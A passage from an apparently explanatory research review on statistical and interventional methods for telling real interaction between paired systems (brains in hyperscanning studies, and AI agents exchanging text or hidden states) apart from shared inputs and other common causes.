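The second column gives scores for rhythms about as regular as those in Burgess's human recordings. Coherence measures how consistently two signals are related at a given frequency, and partial directed coherence measures how well one signal's past predicts the other.

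The best measures in this test also had weaknesses. When Burgess delayed the relationship by 100 milliseconds, the mutual information between simultaneous values no longer responded to the coupling. Partial directed coherence, which is designed for delayed effects, did better than before but still responded more to regularity than to coupling. A low score for simultaneous values therefore does not rule out delayed influence. For example, one AI agent's message may affect another's state only on the next turn.

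The second test used EEG recordings of ten people, each made in a separate session. Burgess combined the ten people into all 45 possible pseudo-pairs and looked for links across the 784 pairings of the 28 electrodes on one head with the 28 on the other. One comparison was between the second before and the second after a picture of a face appeared, and the other was between resting with eyes open and with eyes closed.

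The phase-locking value produced by far the most false connections. After a face appeared, it rose significantly for 145 of the 784 links in the theta band (4–8 cycles per second). When people closed their eyes, it rose for 170 links in the alpha band (8–12 cycles per second) and fell for 54 in the theta band. Circular correlation and partial directed coherence produced only a few significant changes, mostly weak and including both increases and decreases, as expected from chance. The exception was a cluster of links to a single electrode in the partial directed coherence results.

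The false connections from the phase-locking value came from a real difference between the conditions, not from chance. Burgess repeatedly swapped data between the two conditions at random and recorded the largest difference each time. He used these differences to set a significance threshold with only a 5% probability of finding even one increase by chance among the 784 links in a comparison. This shuffle tests whether the scores differ between the conditions, and they did, because closing the eyes strengthens the alpha rhythm in most people and makes its timing more regular. As in the simulations, greater regularity raised the phase-locking value without any connection. Recording more people or using a stricter threshold would not have helped, because the same change would occur in almost any group.

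The error came from treating a change in the score as a change in coupling. An experiment with AI agents could repeat this error if it compared agents that work together with agents that work alone, and only the first group had to follow a strict turn format. The format could make the agents' states more regular and raise some dependence scores even without any interaction. *Studying naturalistic human communication using dual-EEG and audio-visual recordings* (Mazzini, Holler and Drijvers, 2023) advises against comparing a condition that has an external stimulus with one that does not, for a similar reason. Pseudo-pairs from each condition would also reveal the problem, since their scores would change in the same way as those of real pairs.

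### When partners agree on a rule beforehand

A pseudo-pair can match a real pair's stimuli and schedule but lack something the real partners share, such as an agreed rule. Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Collaborative rule learning promotes interbrain information alignment*. They recorded EEG from 24 pairs of people who were categorising 16 images. The images had thick or thin lines, wavy or straight lines, high or low contrast, and a circular or square shape. Before the recorded trials, each pair talked and chose two of these four features to sort the images into four groups.

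The partners then sat back to back and saw the same images at the same time on separate screens, each for 100 milliseconds. The response buttons appeared only after one second, and their order changed on every trial, so brain activity recorded before the buttons appeared could not reflect preparation for a particular button press.

Like Varlet and Grootswagers, the researchers compared partners' tables of response similarities. They called the resulting score "information alignment". For their baseline, they formed random pseudo-pairs 10,000 times, combining only people who had seen the images in the same order.

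Real pairs and pseudo-pairs had similar alignment from 45 to 180 milliseconds after an image appeared, with no significant difference, so seeing the same image was evidently enough to produce it. Later alignment was specific to real pairs, which scored significantly higher than pseudo-pairs at 185–240, 325–360 and 370–425 milliseconds. This later alignment was also more sustained in the second half of the experiment.

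This later alignment does not require any exchange between the partners during a trial. Two people who both sort by shape and contrast are likely to pay attention to those features, and their brains may respond similarly for that reason. The shared rule is then a common cause. Different pairs had chosen different features, so most pseudo-pairs combined people with different rules, and random re-pairing therefore removes the effect of the shared rule along with any effect of interaction.

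Moerel and colleagues tested this explanation in an exploratory analysis. They formed 44 pseudo-pairs from people who had independently chosen the same two features and had seen the images in the same order. These pseudo-pairs were more aligned in the second half of the experiment than in the first, as we would expect if practice strengthened the effect of the rule. But real pairs were still more aligned than pseudo-pairs, at 335–435 milliseconds in the first half and at some points between 570 and 875 milliseconds in the second. The agreed features therefore explain some of the later alignment but probably not all of it. The sample was also small, and the paper reports excluding six of the 24 pairs but analysing 16, not the 18 that should remain.

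Besides choosing the same features, the real partners had agreed which group was number 1, 2, 3 or 4, and two pairs with the same features could have numbered the groups differently. After each trial, both partners saw the same coloured signal, which showed whether both, one or neither had answered correctly. They could also talk during 19 breaks. Moerel and colleagues suggest that the feedback and conversation helped each pair to develop its own strategy.

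Some of these are forms of interaction. One partner's answer could change the feedback and so affect how the other approached the next trial, and they could influence each other directly by talking. But all of this happened before the measured response. In the second after an image appeared, the partners were not allowed to talk, could not see each other's answers and had not yet received feedback. The later alignment is therefore better evidence that earlier interaction had a lasting effect than that the two brains influenced each other at that moment.

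The effect also depended on the task. Before and after the main experiment, the same people counted immediate repetitions in a rapid stream of the images, a task in which the groups did not matter. Partners' responses were aligned only at 60–145 milliseconds, and real pairs did not differ from pseudo-pairs. This makes it less likely that the later alignment in the main experiment came only from sitting in the same room or knowing the same person.

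For a stronger baseline, the researcher could leave the partners less to decide by assigning the same features and group numbers to many pairs and preventing conversation during the breaks. Real pairs and pseudo-pairs would then differ mainly in the feedback signal. With AI agents, the researcher could similarly give every pair the same written plan before the episode starts. If the agents write the plan themselves, the two members of a pseudo-pair will have different plans because they come from different episodes, and real pairs may score higher even if the partners exchange no messages afterwards.

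## Can statistical adjustment or time order rule out a common cause?

Statistical adjustment can rule out a common cause if the researcher has recorded it accurately and can work out how it affects both systems, but not if nobody recorded it. Time order can't rule out an unrecorded cause either, because a common signal may reach one system before the other. Adjustment is especially difficult when language models exchange text, because the text is both a common input and the channel between them.

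### Holding a common cause fixed

The simplest adjustment is partial correlation. As Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, define it, the researcher predicts each state from the common cause $X$ with a linear regression, then correlates the prediction errors. This gives

$$\rho_{AB\cdot X} = \frac{\rho_{AB} - \rho_{AX}\,\rho_{BX}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AX}^2)(1-\rho_{BX}^2)}}.$$

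In the linear example, where each state is the common input $X$ plus private noise, the states have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and about 0.894 with $X$. The product of their correlations with $X$ is also 0.8, so the numerator of the partial correlation is zero, as it should be when the input accounts for all the dependence. Deconfounded CKA makes the same kind of adjustment to tables of similarities.

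Conditional mutual information covers relations of any shape:

$$I(A;B\mid X) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_{a,b} p(a,b\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(a,b\mid x)}{p(a\mid x)\,p(b\mid x)}.$$

This is the mutual information between the states at each value of $X$, averaged over the values. It is zero only if the two states are independent given $X$.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, point out that holding a variable fixed can add dependence as well as remove it, so conditional mutual information is not simply what remains after subtracting the effect of $X$. Dependence is added, for example, when a researcher compares two unrelated agents only in episodes where both had the same result. To avoid this, researchers should generally adjust only for variables that neither system could have affected.

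### Signal and noise correlation

Neuroscientists can often avoid modelling the effect of a stimulus by repeating it. If an animal sees the same image many times, differences between two neurons' responses from one presentation to the next cannot come from the image. This lets researchers separate two kinds of correlation:

- Signal correlation is the correlation, across stimuli, between the two neurons' average responses. It is high if both respond strongly to the same stimuli.
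- Noise correlation is the correlation between the neurons' deviations from those averages on individual presentations.

*Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels* describes this calculation for 72 moving striped patterns. The researchers correlated two neurons' average responses to each pattern to get the signal correlation. They then subtracted these averages from the neurons' individual responses to each pattern and correlated what was left.

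An average over a few presentations still contains some noise. Researchers can also estimate the effect of the stimulus by pairing one neuron's response on one presentation with the other neuron's response on a different presentation of the same stimulus. They call the resulting correlation the shift predictor (*Incremental Mutual Information*). The method is like re-pairing AI agents that had the same prompt.

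*Encoding of Naturalistic Stimuli by Local Field Potential Spectra* notes that noise correlation excludes all effects of shared stimulation because the stimulus is fixed. But it does not exclude other common causes, such as the animal's alertness, which may vary between presentations and affect both neurons.

Researchers can do the same with language models that choose words at random. They give both models the same prompt many times, let each write some text, and record the states that follow. The signal correlation is 1 in both the linear example and the version where A also influences B, but the noise correlation is 0 in the first and 0.30 in the second.

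The models need some private randomness for this to work. A frozen model's state when it finishes reading a prompt is practically the same every time, so it has no variation to correlate until the model has written something. The models also need separate random seeds. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) ran different models with the same seed, so that the same random numbers determined each model's choice of words. As a result, they needed up to 75% fewer samples to compare the models' accuracy. In a study of interaction, however, a shared seed could create noise correlation between models that have no channel between them. For example, two copies of one model with the same prompt and seed would normally write identical text.

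### Residual confounding

Adjusting for an imperfect measurement removes only part of a common cause's effect. Suppose that in the linear example the researcher does not observe $X$ itself, but $X$ plus an error with variance 0.25. The measurement leaves part of $X$ unexplained, with variance 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2, and this part still affects both models. After the adjustment, the states have a covariance of 0.2 and each has a variance of 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, so

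$$\rho_{AB\cdot X'} = \frac{0.2}{0.45} \approx 0.44,$$

where $X'$ is the measurement. The models do not interact at all, yet this is higher than the 0.30 that remained when A influenced B and the researcher measured $X$ perfectly. Collecting more samples makes the estimate of 0.44 more precise but does not bring it closer to zero. Statisticians call this residual confounding.

| Variance of the measurement error | Partial correlation with no interaction |
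|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| No adjustment | 0.80 |

Even the 0.16 in the third row would usually be statistically significant with a few hundred samples.

A second measurement of $X$ can solve the problem if its errors are independent of the first one's. The covariance between the two measurements then estimates the variance of $X$ without the error, and the researcher can use this estimate to correct the adjustment. But the errors may not be independent. For example, two similar language models summarising the same prompt may leave out the same details.

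Researchers who study AI agents often have the exact prompts, but their adjustments can still suffer from measurement error. A prompt can contain thousands of words, so they usually have to reduce it to a topic label or a list of numbers before adjusting for it. Anything this summary omits can still affect both models.

### Why no test works in every case

Shah and Peters proved that there is no good general-purpose test of conditional independence when the conditioning variable is continuous. If a test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, however the common cause affects the two states, it will also detect real conditional dependence at most 5% of the time. This is no better than reporting dependence at random one time in 20, and neither stronger dependence nor more samples can raise the 5% limit.

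*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two variables that both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of $X$ and are otherwise independent. $X$ explains all of their dependence, but anyone who did not know to look at that digit would conclude that the variables were strongly dependent and that $X$ was irrelevant. For any given test and any case of real conditional dependence, there is a case like this one that the test cannot distinguish from it.

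Many tests are only guaranteed to approach the right false-alarm rate as the sample grows. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that even these tests have almost no power against some kinds of dependence. But the limit is less severe for them. Sutherland also constructed a test that does better than chance against every kind of conditional dependence. Its power approaches 100% for dependence above a chosen strength.

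Researchers have to make assumptions about how $X$ affects the states. Shah and Peters propose predicting each state from $X$ with any suitable regression method and testing whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid if the predictions are accurate enough. The product of the two regressions' mean squared errors in estimating the average state at each value of $X$ must shrink faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. He and colleagues found that, in a related family of tests, errors in the regression step cause false positives. Settings that made the tests more sensitive to real dependence also tended to produce more false positives. A significant result may therefore mean only that the regression missed part of the common input's effect.

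Even perfectly predicting two variables' averages from a common cause $X$ does not always remove the dependence it creates. Shah and Peters give an example in which $X$ changes how much the two variables vary but not their averages. The prediction errors are uncorrelated but tend to be large at the same time, so a test for any kind of dependence between them would wrongly suggest a direct link. An ambiguous prompt could have this effect by making two models' answers more variable.

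The impossibility result has two exceptions that are useful for AI experiments. The first is when $X$ has only a few possible values, such as eight scenarios, because the researcher can then test for ordinary independence within each one. Text is also discrete, but if every prompt in the data is different, there is only one sample per prompt, which is too few for this test.

The other exception is when the researcher knows the probabilities of one system's states for each value of $X$. This is rarely true of a brain, but a researcher can run a frozen model on the same prompt as often as necessary. That makes it possible to use what Sutherland calls a conditional randomization test:

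1. Record both models' states in many episodes, with A's state taken after it has written something, and calculate how strongly they are associated.
2. For each episode, run A again on the same prompt with new random draws, without sending the result to B.
3. Replace A's original states with the new ones and recalculate the association. Repeat this 99 times.
4. If the original association is higher than all 99 others, the p-value is 0.01.

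If B's state has no connection to A's random draws, A's original run is equivalent to the 99 others. A significant result therefore means that something linked B to the particular words A happened to write. That could be a channel between the models or a shared random seed, but not the content of A's prompt.

### When models exchange only text

For this test, the researcher has to fix what A read before writing, not what B read afterwards. A frozen model's prompt determines its state, so if we fix B's full prompt $P_B$, B's state cannot vary, and

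$$I(H_A;H_B\mid P_B) = 0.$$

This is true however strongly A influenced B, because fixing B's full prompt also fixes A's message.

In practice, B's state can vary slightly even when its prompt does not. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that computers round the results of additions, so the total can depend on the order of the additions, which can in turn depend on which other requests the computer is processing. If two words are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one the model chooses. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 32-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than the usual 16-bit formats, almost eliminated this variation across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Rounding is not a reliable source of private noise, because two agents on the same server may experience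 the same changes in workload.

Fixing the whole transcript can remove all the dependence even if each agent has private instructions. Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the agents' instructions, drawn independently, and suppose that each message depends only on the writer's instructions, the earlier messages and the writer's own random draws. The probability of a transcript $T$ is then the product of the probabilities of A's messages and the probabilities of B's messages:

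$$p(T\mid s_A,s_B) = f(s_A,T)\,g(s_B,T).$$

It follows that

$$p(s_A,s_B\mid T) \;\propto\; \big[p(s_A)\,f(s_A,T)\big]\,\big[p(s_B)\,g(s_B,T)\big].$$

The right-hand side has one factor for each agent, so the two sets of instructions are still independent once we fix the transcript, and so are the agents' states. If the states are still dependent, something outside the transcript must link them, such as a secret instruction that both received or a hidden channel. We can therefore use the calculation to detect hidden common causes, but not to tell whether the agents influenced each other through their messages.

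The transcript has two roles because the agents keep adding to it. Any text already there when A writes a message can affect both that message and B's later state, so it is a common input. A's new message is then the channel. What the researcher can safely hold fixed depends on which influence they want to measure:

| Part of the conversation | Hold it fixed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, scenario, template and turn number | Yes | The agents cannot change them |
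| Documents and user messages sent on a fixed schedule | Yes | They do not depend on what the agents do |
| Text before A's latest message | Only to measure the effect of the latest message | It is a common input, but it also carries A's earlier influence |
| A's latest message | No | It is the channel |
| B's replies to A | No, if they came after the influence in question | They may be how A's influence persists |
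| Summaries of the result, such as whether the agents agreed | No | Both agents affect them, so fixing them can create dependence |

### Granger causality and transfer entropy

If A influences B, A's past should help to predict B's future. Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, is a test based on this idea. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, describes the method, which for two models would work as follows:

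1. Predict B's state at each step from B's own past and the past of any other recorded variables, apart from A.
2. Make the prediction again with A's past included.
3. Compare the variances of the prediction errors:

$$F_{A\to B} = \ln\frac{\text{error variance without A's past}}{\text{error variance with A's past}}.$$

4. Test whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce, then repeat the analysis with A and B swapped.

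A value of zero means A's past adds nothing. The first step includes B's past because A's past might otherwise seem useful merely for repeating information already in B's past. As Elvira stresses, the name is misleading, because the method detects whether one signal helps predict another, not whether it causes the other.

The standard version uses linear predictions. Transfer entropy, which Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced, extends the idea to relations of any shape:

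$$T_{A\to B} = I(B_t;\,A_{\text{past}}\mid B_{\text{past}}).$$

For jointly normal variables, the transfer entropy from A to B, measured in nats, equals half of $F_{A\to B}$. Schreiber calculated transfer entropy for the heart rate and breathing rate of a sleeping person with sleep apnoea, and found more information passing from heart to breath than from breath to heart. But he acknowledged that both signals might have been responding to a common external trigger. A researcher who knows and records the trigger can also hold it fixed in the calculation.

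Goodall, Luppi and Mediano adapted transfer entropy to conversations in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026). They used a language model to predict what one speaker would write next, then measured how much worse the prediction became when the model could not draw directly on the other speaker's earlier messages. In 300 conversations where one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, the persuader's messages improved predictions of the other person's replies by 1.70 bits per token on average, compared with 0.05 bits in the other direction. The method accounts for common input that appears in the transcript, but not for what the speakers knew beforehand. It also changes only what the language model can use, not what the person read. The asymmetry therefore shows whose messages were more useful for prediction, which may partly reflect the persuader's role in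 asking the questions.

### How a common signal can create a false direction

*Causality Networks* (2014) gives a simple example in which a common signal reaches one system a step before the other. To apply it to two models, let $s_t$ be a signal that takes a new, independent value at every step, and let

$$H_{A,t} = s_t + e_{A,t}, \qquad H_{B,t} = s_{t-1} + e_{B,t}.$$

As in the linear example, the signal has variance 1 and each model's private noise has variance 0.25. The noise is redrawn at every step, and there is no channel between the models.

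B's own past contains only older values of the signal, so it does not help to predict B's next state. The error variance is the full 1.25. But A's previous state contains $s_{t-1}$, the value that is about to reach B. Including it reduces the error variance to 1.25 − 1/1.25 = 0.45, so

$$F_{A\to B} = \ln\frac{1.25}{0.45} \approx 1.02.$$

The transfer entropy is half of this, 0.51 nats or 0.74 bits. B's past contains only values of the signal that A has already received, so $F_{B\to A}$ is zero. The analysis would therefore suggest that A strongly influences B and that B does not influence A, although neither affects the other.

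If the signal reached both models at the same step, both values would be zero. Arai (2019), in *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence*, found in simulations that a simultaneous common input does not create a false direction, while a delayed one can. This depends on the signal having no memory, however. Suppose each value of the signal is 0.9 times the previous value plus a new random part. Each model's past then helps to estimate the signal more accurately, which improves predictions of the other model:

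| Common signal | $F_{A\to B}$ | $F_{B\to A}$ |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, reaches both at the same step | 0 | 0 |
| No memory, reaches A one step earlier | 1.02 | 0 |
| Has memory, reaches both at the same step | 0.08 | 0.08 |

AI agents often take turns, so a document added to a shared workspace may always reach the same agent first, and that agent would appear to lead the other. Adjusting for the document would solve this problem, but only if the document is recorded accurately. In the second row of the table, adjusting for the signal measured with an error variance of 0.25 reduces $F_{A\to B}$ from 1.02 to 0.22, not to zero.

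Statistical corrections for an unrecorded signal rely on further assumptions. Arai's method assumes that real influence carries A's whole previous state to B, while the common signal appears only in the part of A's state that its own past cannot predict. In the example above, A's past predicts none of its state, so that part is the whole state and the method cannot separate real influence from the common signal. Another approach is to run the recordings backwards and check that the apparent direction of influence reverses. It does in the example, because B's states then come before A's. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) confirms that this check cannot rule out a hidden common cause. Elvira describes newer methods that can flag a link as possibly due to a hidden common cause but do not recover the cause.

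The methods can also miss real influence. Elvira simulated a chain of five variables in which each affected the next, and recorded 500 steps. Granger causality found all the links when the measurements were perfect, but only 38% of them when the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 2.

James and colleagues show that transfer entropy can be zero even when one variable affects another and there is no noise. Suppose two agents vote yes or no at random, and at the next step a third agent's neuron is 1 if the votes differed and 0 if they matched. Both votes affect the neuron, but neither helps predict it unless we also know the other, so the transfer entropy from each voter is zero. Conditioning on one voter's past raises the transfer entropy from the other to 1 bit, but that bit comes from the two votes together and shouldn't be attributed to either one.

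### Direction in paired brain recordings

In *Directionality of Interpersonal Neural Influence in Functional Near‐Infrared Spectroscopy Hyperscanning* (2025), Shadaydeh, Noering and colleagues tested whether such methods could find a known direction of influence between two people. They studied 11 pairs and excluded one because of poor data. In each pair, one person, the Model, watched a video of a hand or foot tapping and copied it. The other, the Imitator, could not see the video and copied the Model. The researchers measured changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain.

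The analysis found statistically significant influence in both directions, even while both people sat still. The researchers attributed this to common factors such as bodily rhythms and measurement noise, and tried to remove it in several ways:

- They subtracted the Imitator-to-Model value from the Model-to-Imitator value at each frequency.
- They ignored higher frequencies, where movement was more likely to affect the signal.
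- They required the difference to exceed the one they found in sensors that mainly recorded blood flow in the scalp.
- They compared the results with artificial recordings that had the same strength at each frequency but random timing.

With these controls, the method found the correct direction in up to 62% of hand-tapping trials and 71% of foot-tapping trials, depending on the brain region. During rest, it correctly found no influence in 88–93% of intervals. The accuracy for hand tapping is modest, and was only 55% in one region. The 100 trials per task came from ten pairs, so they were not independent.

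Subtraction removes a common signal only if its effect is the same in both directions. Subtraction would give the right answer for the signal with memory in the table above, but not for the signal that reaches A first. It would also cancel real influence if two people affected each other equally. The artificial recordings cannot identify a common cause either, because randomising the timing breaks every link between the two people. The best evidence that the Model influenced the Imitator is the experiment's design, in which only the Model saw the video.

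Other studies have relied on stronger assumptions. In *Directed causal effect with PCMCI in hyperscanning EEG time series*, Silfwerbrand, Koike and colleagues (2024) analysed three pairs of people who took turns leading and following each other in tapping rhythms. Using a method that assumes there are no unmeasured common causes, they reported significant directed links between the partners' brains. The analysis looked back only 50 milliseconds, less than the roughly 160 milliseconds people typically take to tap in response to a sound. Both partners could hear every tap almost as soon as it happened, and the analysis included only the brain signals, so the sound of the tapping could have produced some or all of these links.

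## Which interventions show that one model affects another?

The direct test of whether model A affects model B is to change only what A sends and check whether B's state changes. This is much easier with AI models than with brains, because a researcher can rerun a frozen model with the same prompt and random draws and alter a single message. The hard part is choosing a change that affects only the channel under study.

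### Shared or private inputs, channel open or closed

A good basic experiment has four conditions. The models receive either the same input or private inputs, and the channel from A to B is either open or closed. An extension of the linear example shows what to expect:

$$H_A = X_A + e_A, \qquad H_B = X_B + c\,H_A + e_B.$$

Here $c$ is 0.5 when the channel is open and 0 when it is closed. As before, each input has variance 1 and each model's private noise has variance 0.25. When the models share an input, $X_A = X_B$.

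| | Channel closed | Channel open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared input | Correlation 0.80 (0.74 bits) | Correlation 0.91 (1.25 bits) |
| Private inputs | Correlation 0 (0 bits) | Correlation 0.45 (0.16 bits) |

In the baseline condition, each model receives private inputs and the channel between them is closed. Any dependence measured there comes from estimation bias or an overlooked common cause. Any additional dependence that appears when the channel opens must have come through it.

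A's influence is equally strong in both rows, since raising $H_A$ by 1 raises $H_B$ by 0.5 whenever the channel is open. But opening the channel increases the correlation by 0.45 with private inputs and by only 0.11 with a shared input, so a shared input hides most of the interaction's effect on the correlation.

The result is different for mutual information, which rises by 0.52 bits when the channel opens with a shared input and by only 0.16 bits with private inputs. The rise is larger with a shared input because A's message repeats that input to B, so B's state reflects it more strongly relative to B's own noise. If the researcher holds the shared input fixed, only 0.16 bits remain. The apparent size of the effect with a shared input therefore depends on the measure, whereas with private inputs both measures are zero before the channel opens.

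### Private inputs that cut the channel

The main risk in this experiment is that giving the models private inputs can accidentally close the channel between them. A language-model agent usually receives other agents' messages in its prompt, along with its instructions and documents. If a researcher replaces each agent's whole prompt with independent text, this also removes A's message to B. The dependence will then be zero even if the agents normally influence each other.

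Agents that exchange hidden states can have the same problem. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the last 64 hidden states of the sender's message, adjusts them to resemble ordinary word vectors, and places them in front of the receiver's prompt. Replacing everything at the receiver's input layer would delete the message, so the researcher should work out which parts of the input come from outside rather than from the other agent, and randomise only those. The same question arises for Berg and colleagues' private-input control.

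A working channel can also appear to have no effect when the two models' private inputs are unrelated. If A is planning a holiday and B is checking a tax return, B is unlikely to use anything A sends. A fairer test gives A private information that B needs for its task.

### Tracing private information

A tracer test follows one piece of information from A to B:

1. In each session, give A a randomly chosen fact $R$, such as one of ten code words.
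2. Keep B's other inputs fixed, and let A send its messages as usual.
3. Train a classifier on some sessions to identify $R$ from B's state, and test it on the rest.
4. Close the channel and repeat the test.

Because the researcher chose $R$ at random, anything that $R$ doesn't affect can be related to it only by chance. If there is no path from A to B, $I(R;H_B)=0$ and the classifier will be right about 10% of the time. A reliably higher score means something carried the code word to B. If the score stays high with the channel closed, there is another route, such as a notes file that both agents can read.

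*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) reports a similar test on systems in which one language model passes its key-value cache to another. This cache holds what a model computed at each layer about the text it read. Model A read a list of four pairs of random seven-letter strings. Model B read only a multiple-choice question about which of four strings was paired with a given one. The researchers generated new strings for each question, so B could not have learned the answers in training.

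They compared A's real cache with a cache from a similar list that did not contain the answer, and with the cache from another question. The table gives B's average accuracy over three runs of 500 questions, using the same 8-billion-parameter model as B throughout:

| System | Real cache | Cache from an irrelevant list | Cache from another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS (whole cache) | 100% | 24% | 11% |
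| KVComm (11 of 36 layers) | 32% | 24% | 23% |
| C2C (cache translated for a different model) | 23% | 21% | 23% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the LatentMAS result is very strong evidence that information passed from A to B. The result was replicated in four other models, though one reached only about 85%. When B received the cache from another question, it chose the option indicated by that question's list about 64% of the time. Cheng and colleagues examined B's answers rather than its hidden states, but B's answers depend on those states, so the information must have reached them too.

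A negative result is harder to interpret, because A may have left the tracer out of its message, or the message may have influenced B in some other way. Cheng and colleagues conclude only that they found no transfer of this kind of private information in C2C. They do not conclude that the system's reported improvements on other tasks are false.

A positive result shows that A can influence B, not that it usually does. On ordinary maths and science questions, which B could often answer alone, giving B the LatentMAS cache from a different question hardly changed B's accuracy. In all seven tests with Qwen3 models, the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 2.8 percentage points, the improvement over text messages that LatentMAS's developers reported.

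### Sending information and using it

A message can carry information and still have no effect on the model that receives it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that develop their own signals during training. It distinguishes positive signalling, a statistical dependence between an agent's messages and what that agent observes or does, from positive listening, in which the messages change another agent's behaviour.

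Researchers trained pairs of agents to play simple games in which each could send a message before acting. The rewards for each combination of actions changed every round. The agents' messages contained information about their own next actions, but this was not evidence of communication. The messages they sent were just as informative when the researchers replaced every one with a random message before delivery, throughout training. In games with two actions per player, the mutual information between an agent's message and its action was 0.20 with or without the replacement.

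Each agent's messages were related to its own actions because the same internal layers produced both, so internal differences between planned actions carried over into the messages. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for actions and messages, the mutual information fell to 0.03. They also tested directly whether messages affected the other agent by changing the message and recalculating that agent's action probabilities. The message had almost no effect in 89% of two-action games and over 99% of eight-action games.

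Finding a tracer in A's message is not enough to show that A affects B. For language models, even finding it in B's state may be weak evidence, because almost any change to a prompt alters the state slightly. Cheng and colleagues' test is stronger because B could not answer the question without using the private information.

### Removing and exchanging messages

Closing the channel tests whether messages make any difference, but a missing message can itself disrupt the receiver. Lowe and colleagues warn that setting messages to zero can make a neural network fail even if the messages contained nothing useful, because the network never encountered such inputs in training.

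Cheng and colleagues found that the drop in B's accuracy on medical exam questions depended on what replaced the real cache from A. Replacing it with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while using the cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4 points. Random numbers with the same average and spread as the real cache reduced accuracy to zero. The size of these drops reflects how much the replacement disrupts B as well as how much information B loses from A.

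Exchanging messages between sessions avoids much of this problem. The researcher gives B a real message that A wrote in another session, so the overall set of messages stays the same and only the pairing changes. B runs again with the new message, so its state can respond, which is not possible when old recordings are re-paired. An exchange still misses any influence that all of A's messages share, such as making B more cautious.

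Using both interventions lets a researcher divide up the effect of a channel. If $U$ is B's average accuracy, then

$$U_{\text{own}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{own}} - U_{\text{other}}),$$

where "own" means the message from the same session, "other" a message from another session and "none" no message. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied this to LatentMAS on school maths problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH-500). The results are in percentage points:

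| Model and task | Total effect | Any message | Content from the same session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, closing the channel barely changed accuracy because the messages had two substantial effects that nearly cancelled out. In the last row, most of the improvement came from receiving a message at all, regardless of its content. These figures are imprecise because each comes from only 40 to 100 problems. Cheng and colleagues, using 500 problems in each of five runs, estimated the effect of matching content for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K at 1.52 points instead of 5.17, though the two studies also used different settings.

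Even if the matching message works best, B may have done just as well with a message it wrote itself. Zhang and Emu tested this by having the receiver generate its own message using the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored an estimated 2 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, though the difference was not statistically significant. A's message can therefore affect B without giving B any information it could not have worked out itself.

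Accuracy is also generally a poor measure of influence. Zhang and Emu found that messages sometimes greatly changed the receiver's probabilities for its first word without improving its answers. To test whether A affects B, researchers should measure changes in B's state or probabilities, and use accuracy only to judge whether those changes are useful.

### Substituting a chosen message

In a substitution test, the researcher changes one detail in A's message and predicts how B will respond. If the message gives a meeting time of 3 pm, the researcher changes it to 4 pm and checks whether B plans for 4 pm. The researcher also tries a rewording of similar length that keeps the original time, to measure how much B's state changes in response to any edit.

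A correct prediction is strong evidence that B uses that part of the message. But because the researcher wrote the message, the test does not show that A would ever send it. To test the whole path, the researcher can change the fact in A's private information and let A write its own message.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these interventions. A diffusion language model starts with a blank answer and revises it over several passes, instead of writing one word after another. The researchers gave two such models separate information and trained a small network to pass messages between them. Each message was four vectors of 128 numbers, derived from the sender's hidden state. The language models stayed frozen, and one fixed receiver gave the final answer.

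The first of three tasks required a small model to follow a chain of facts split between the two agents. In the second, agent 0 was told which of ten code words it needed and agent 1 had the list of codes, so agent 0 had to send a request and agent 1 had to send back the answer. The third used science questions with eight options, and each agent had one of two supporting facts.

| Task | No message | Matching message | Message from another example |
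|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Code lookup | 9.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Science questions | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

The researchers also changed facts held by the sender. In the first task, the receiver then changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and chose the new correct answer in 72.9%. In the code task, changing an entry in agent 1's list made agent 0 give the new code every time. The receiver's own information stayed the same, so the new answers could only have come through the channel.

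On the science questions, the receiver scored 34 points higher with matching messages than with mismatched ones, but only 8.2 points higher with matching messages than with no message. The 34-point gap therefore mostly reflects the harm done by mismatched messages. Gazzaev and colleagues also trained the messages to preserve the correct option and took each mismatched message from a question with a different correct option. The receiver may therefore have been following the sender's suggested answer rather than combining two pieces of evidence, though either would count as influence.

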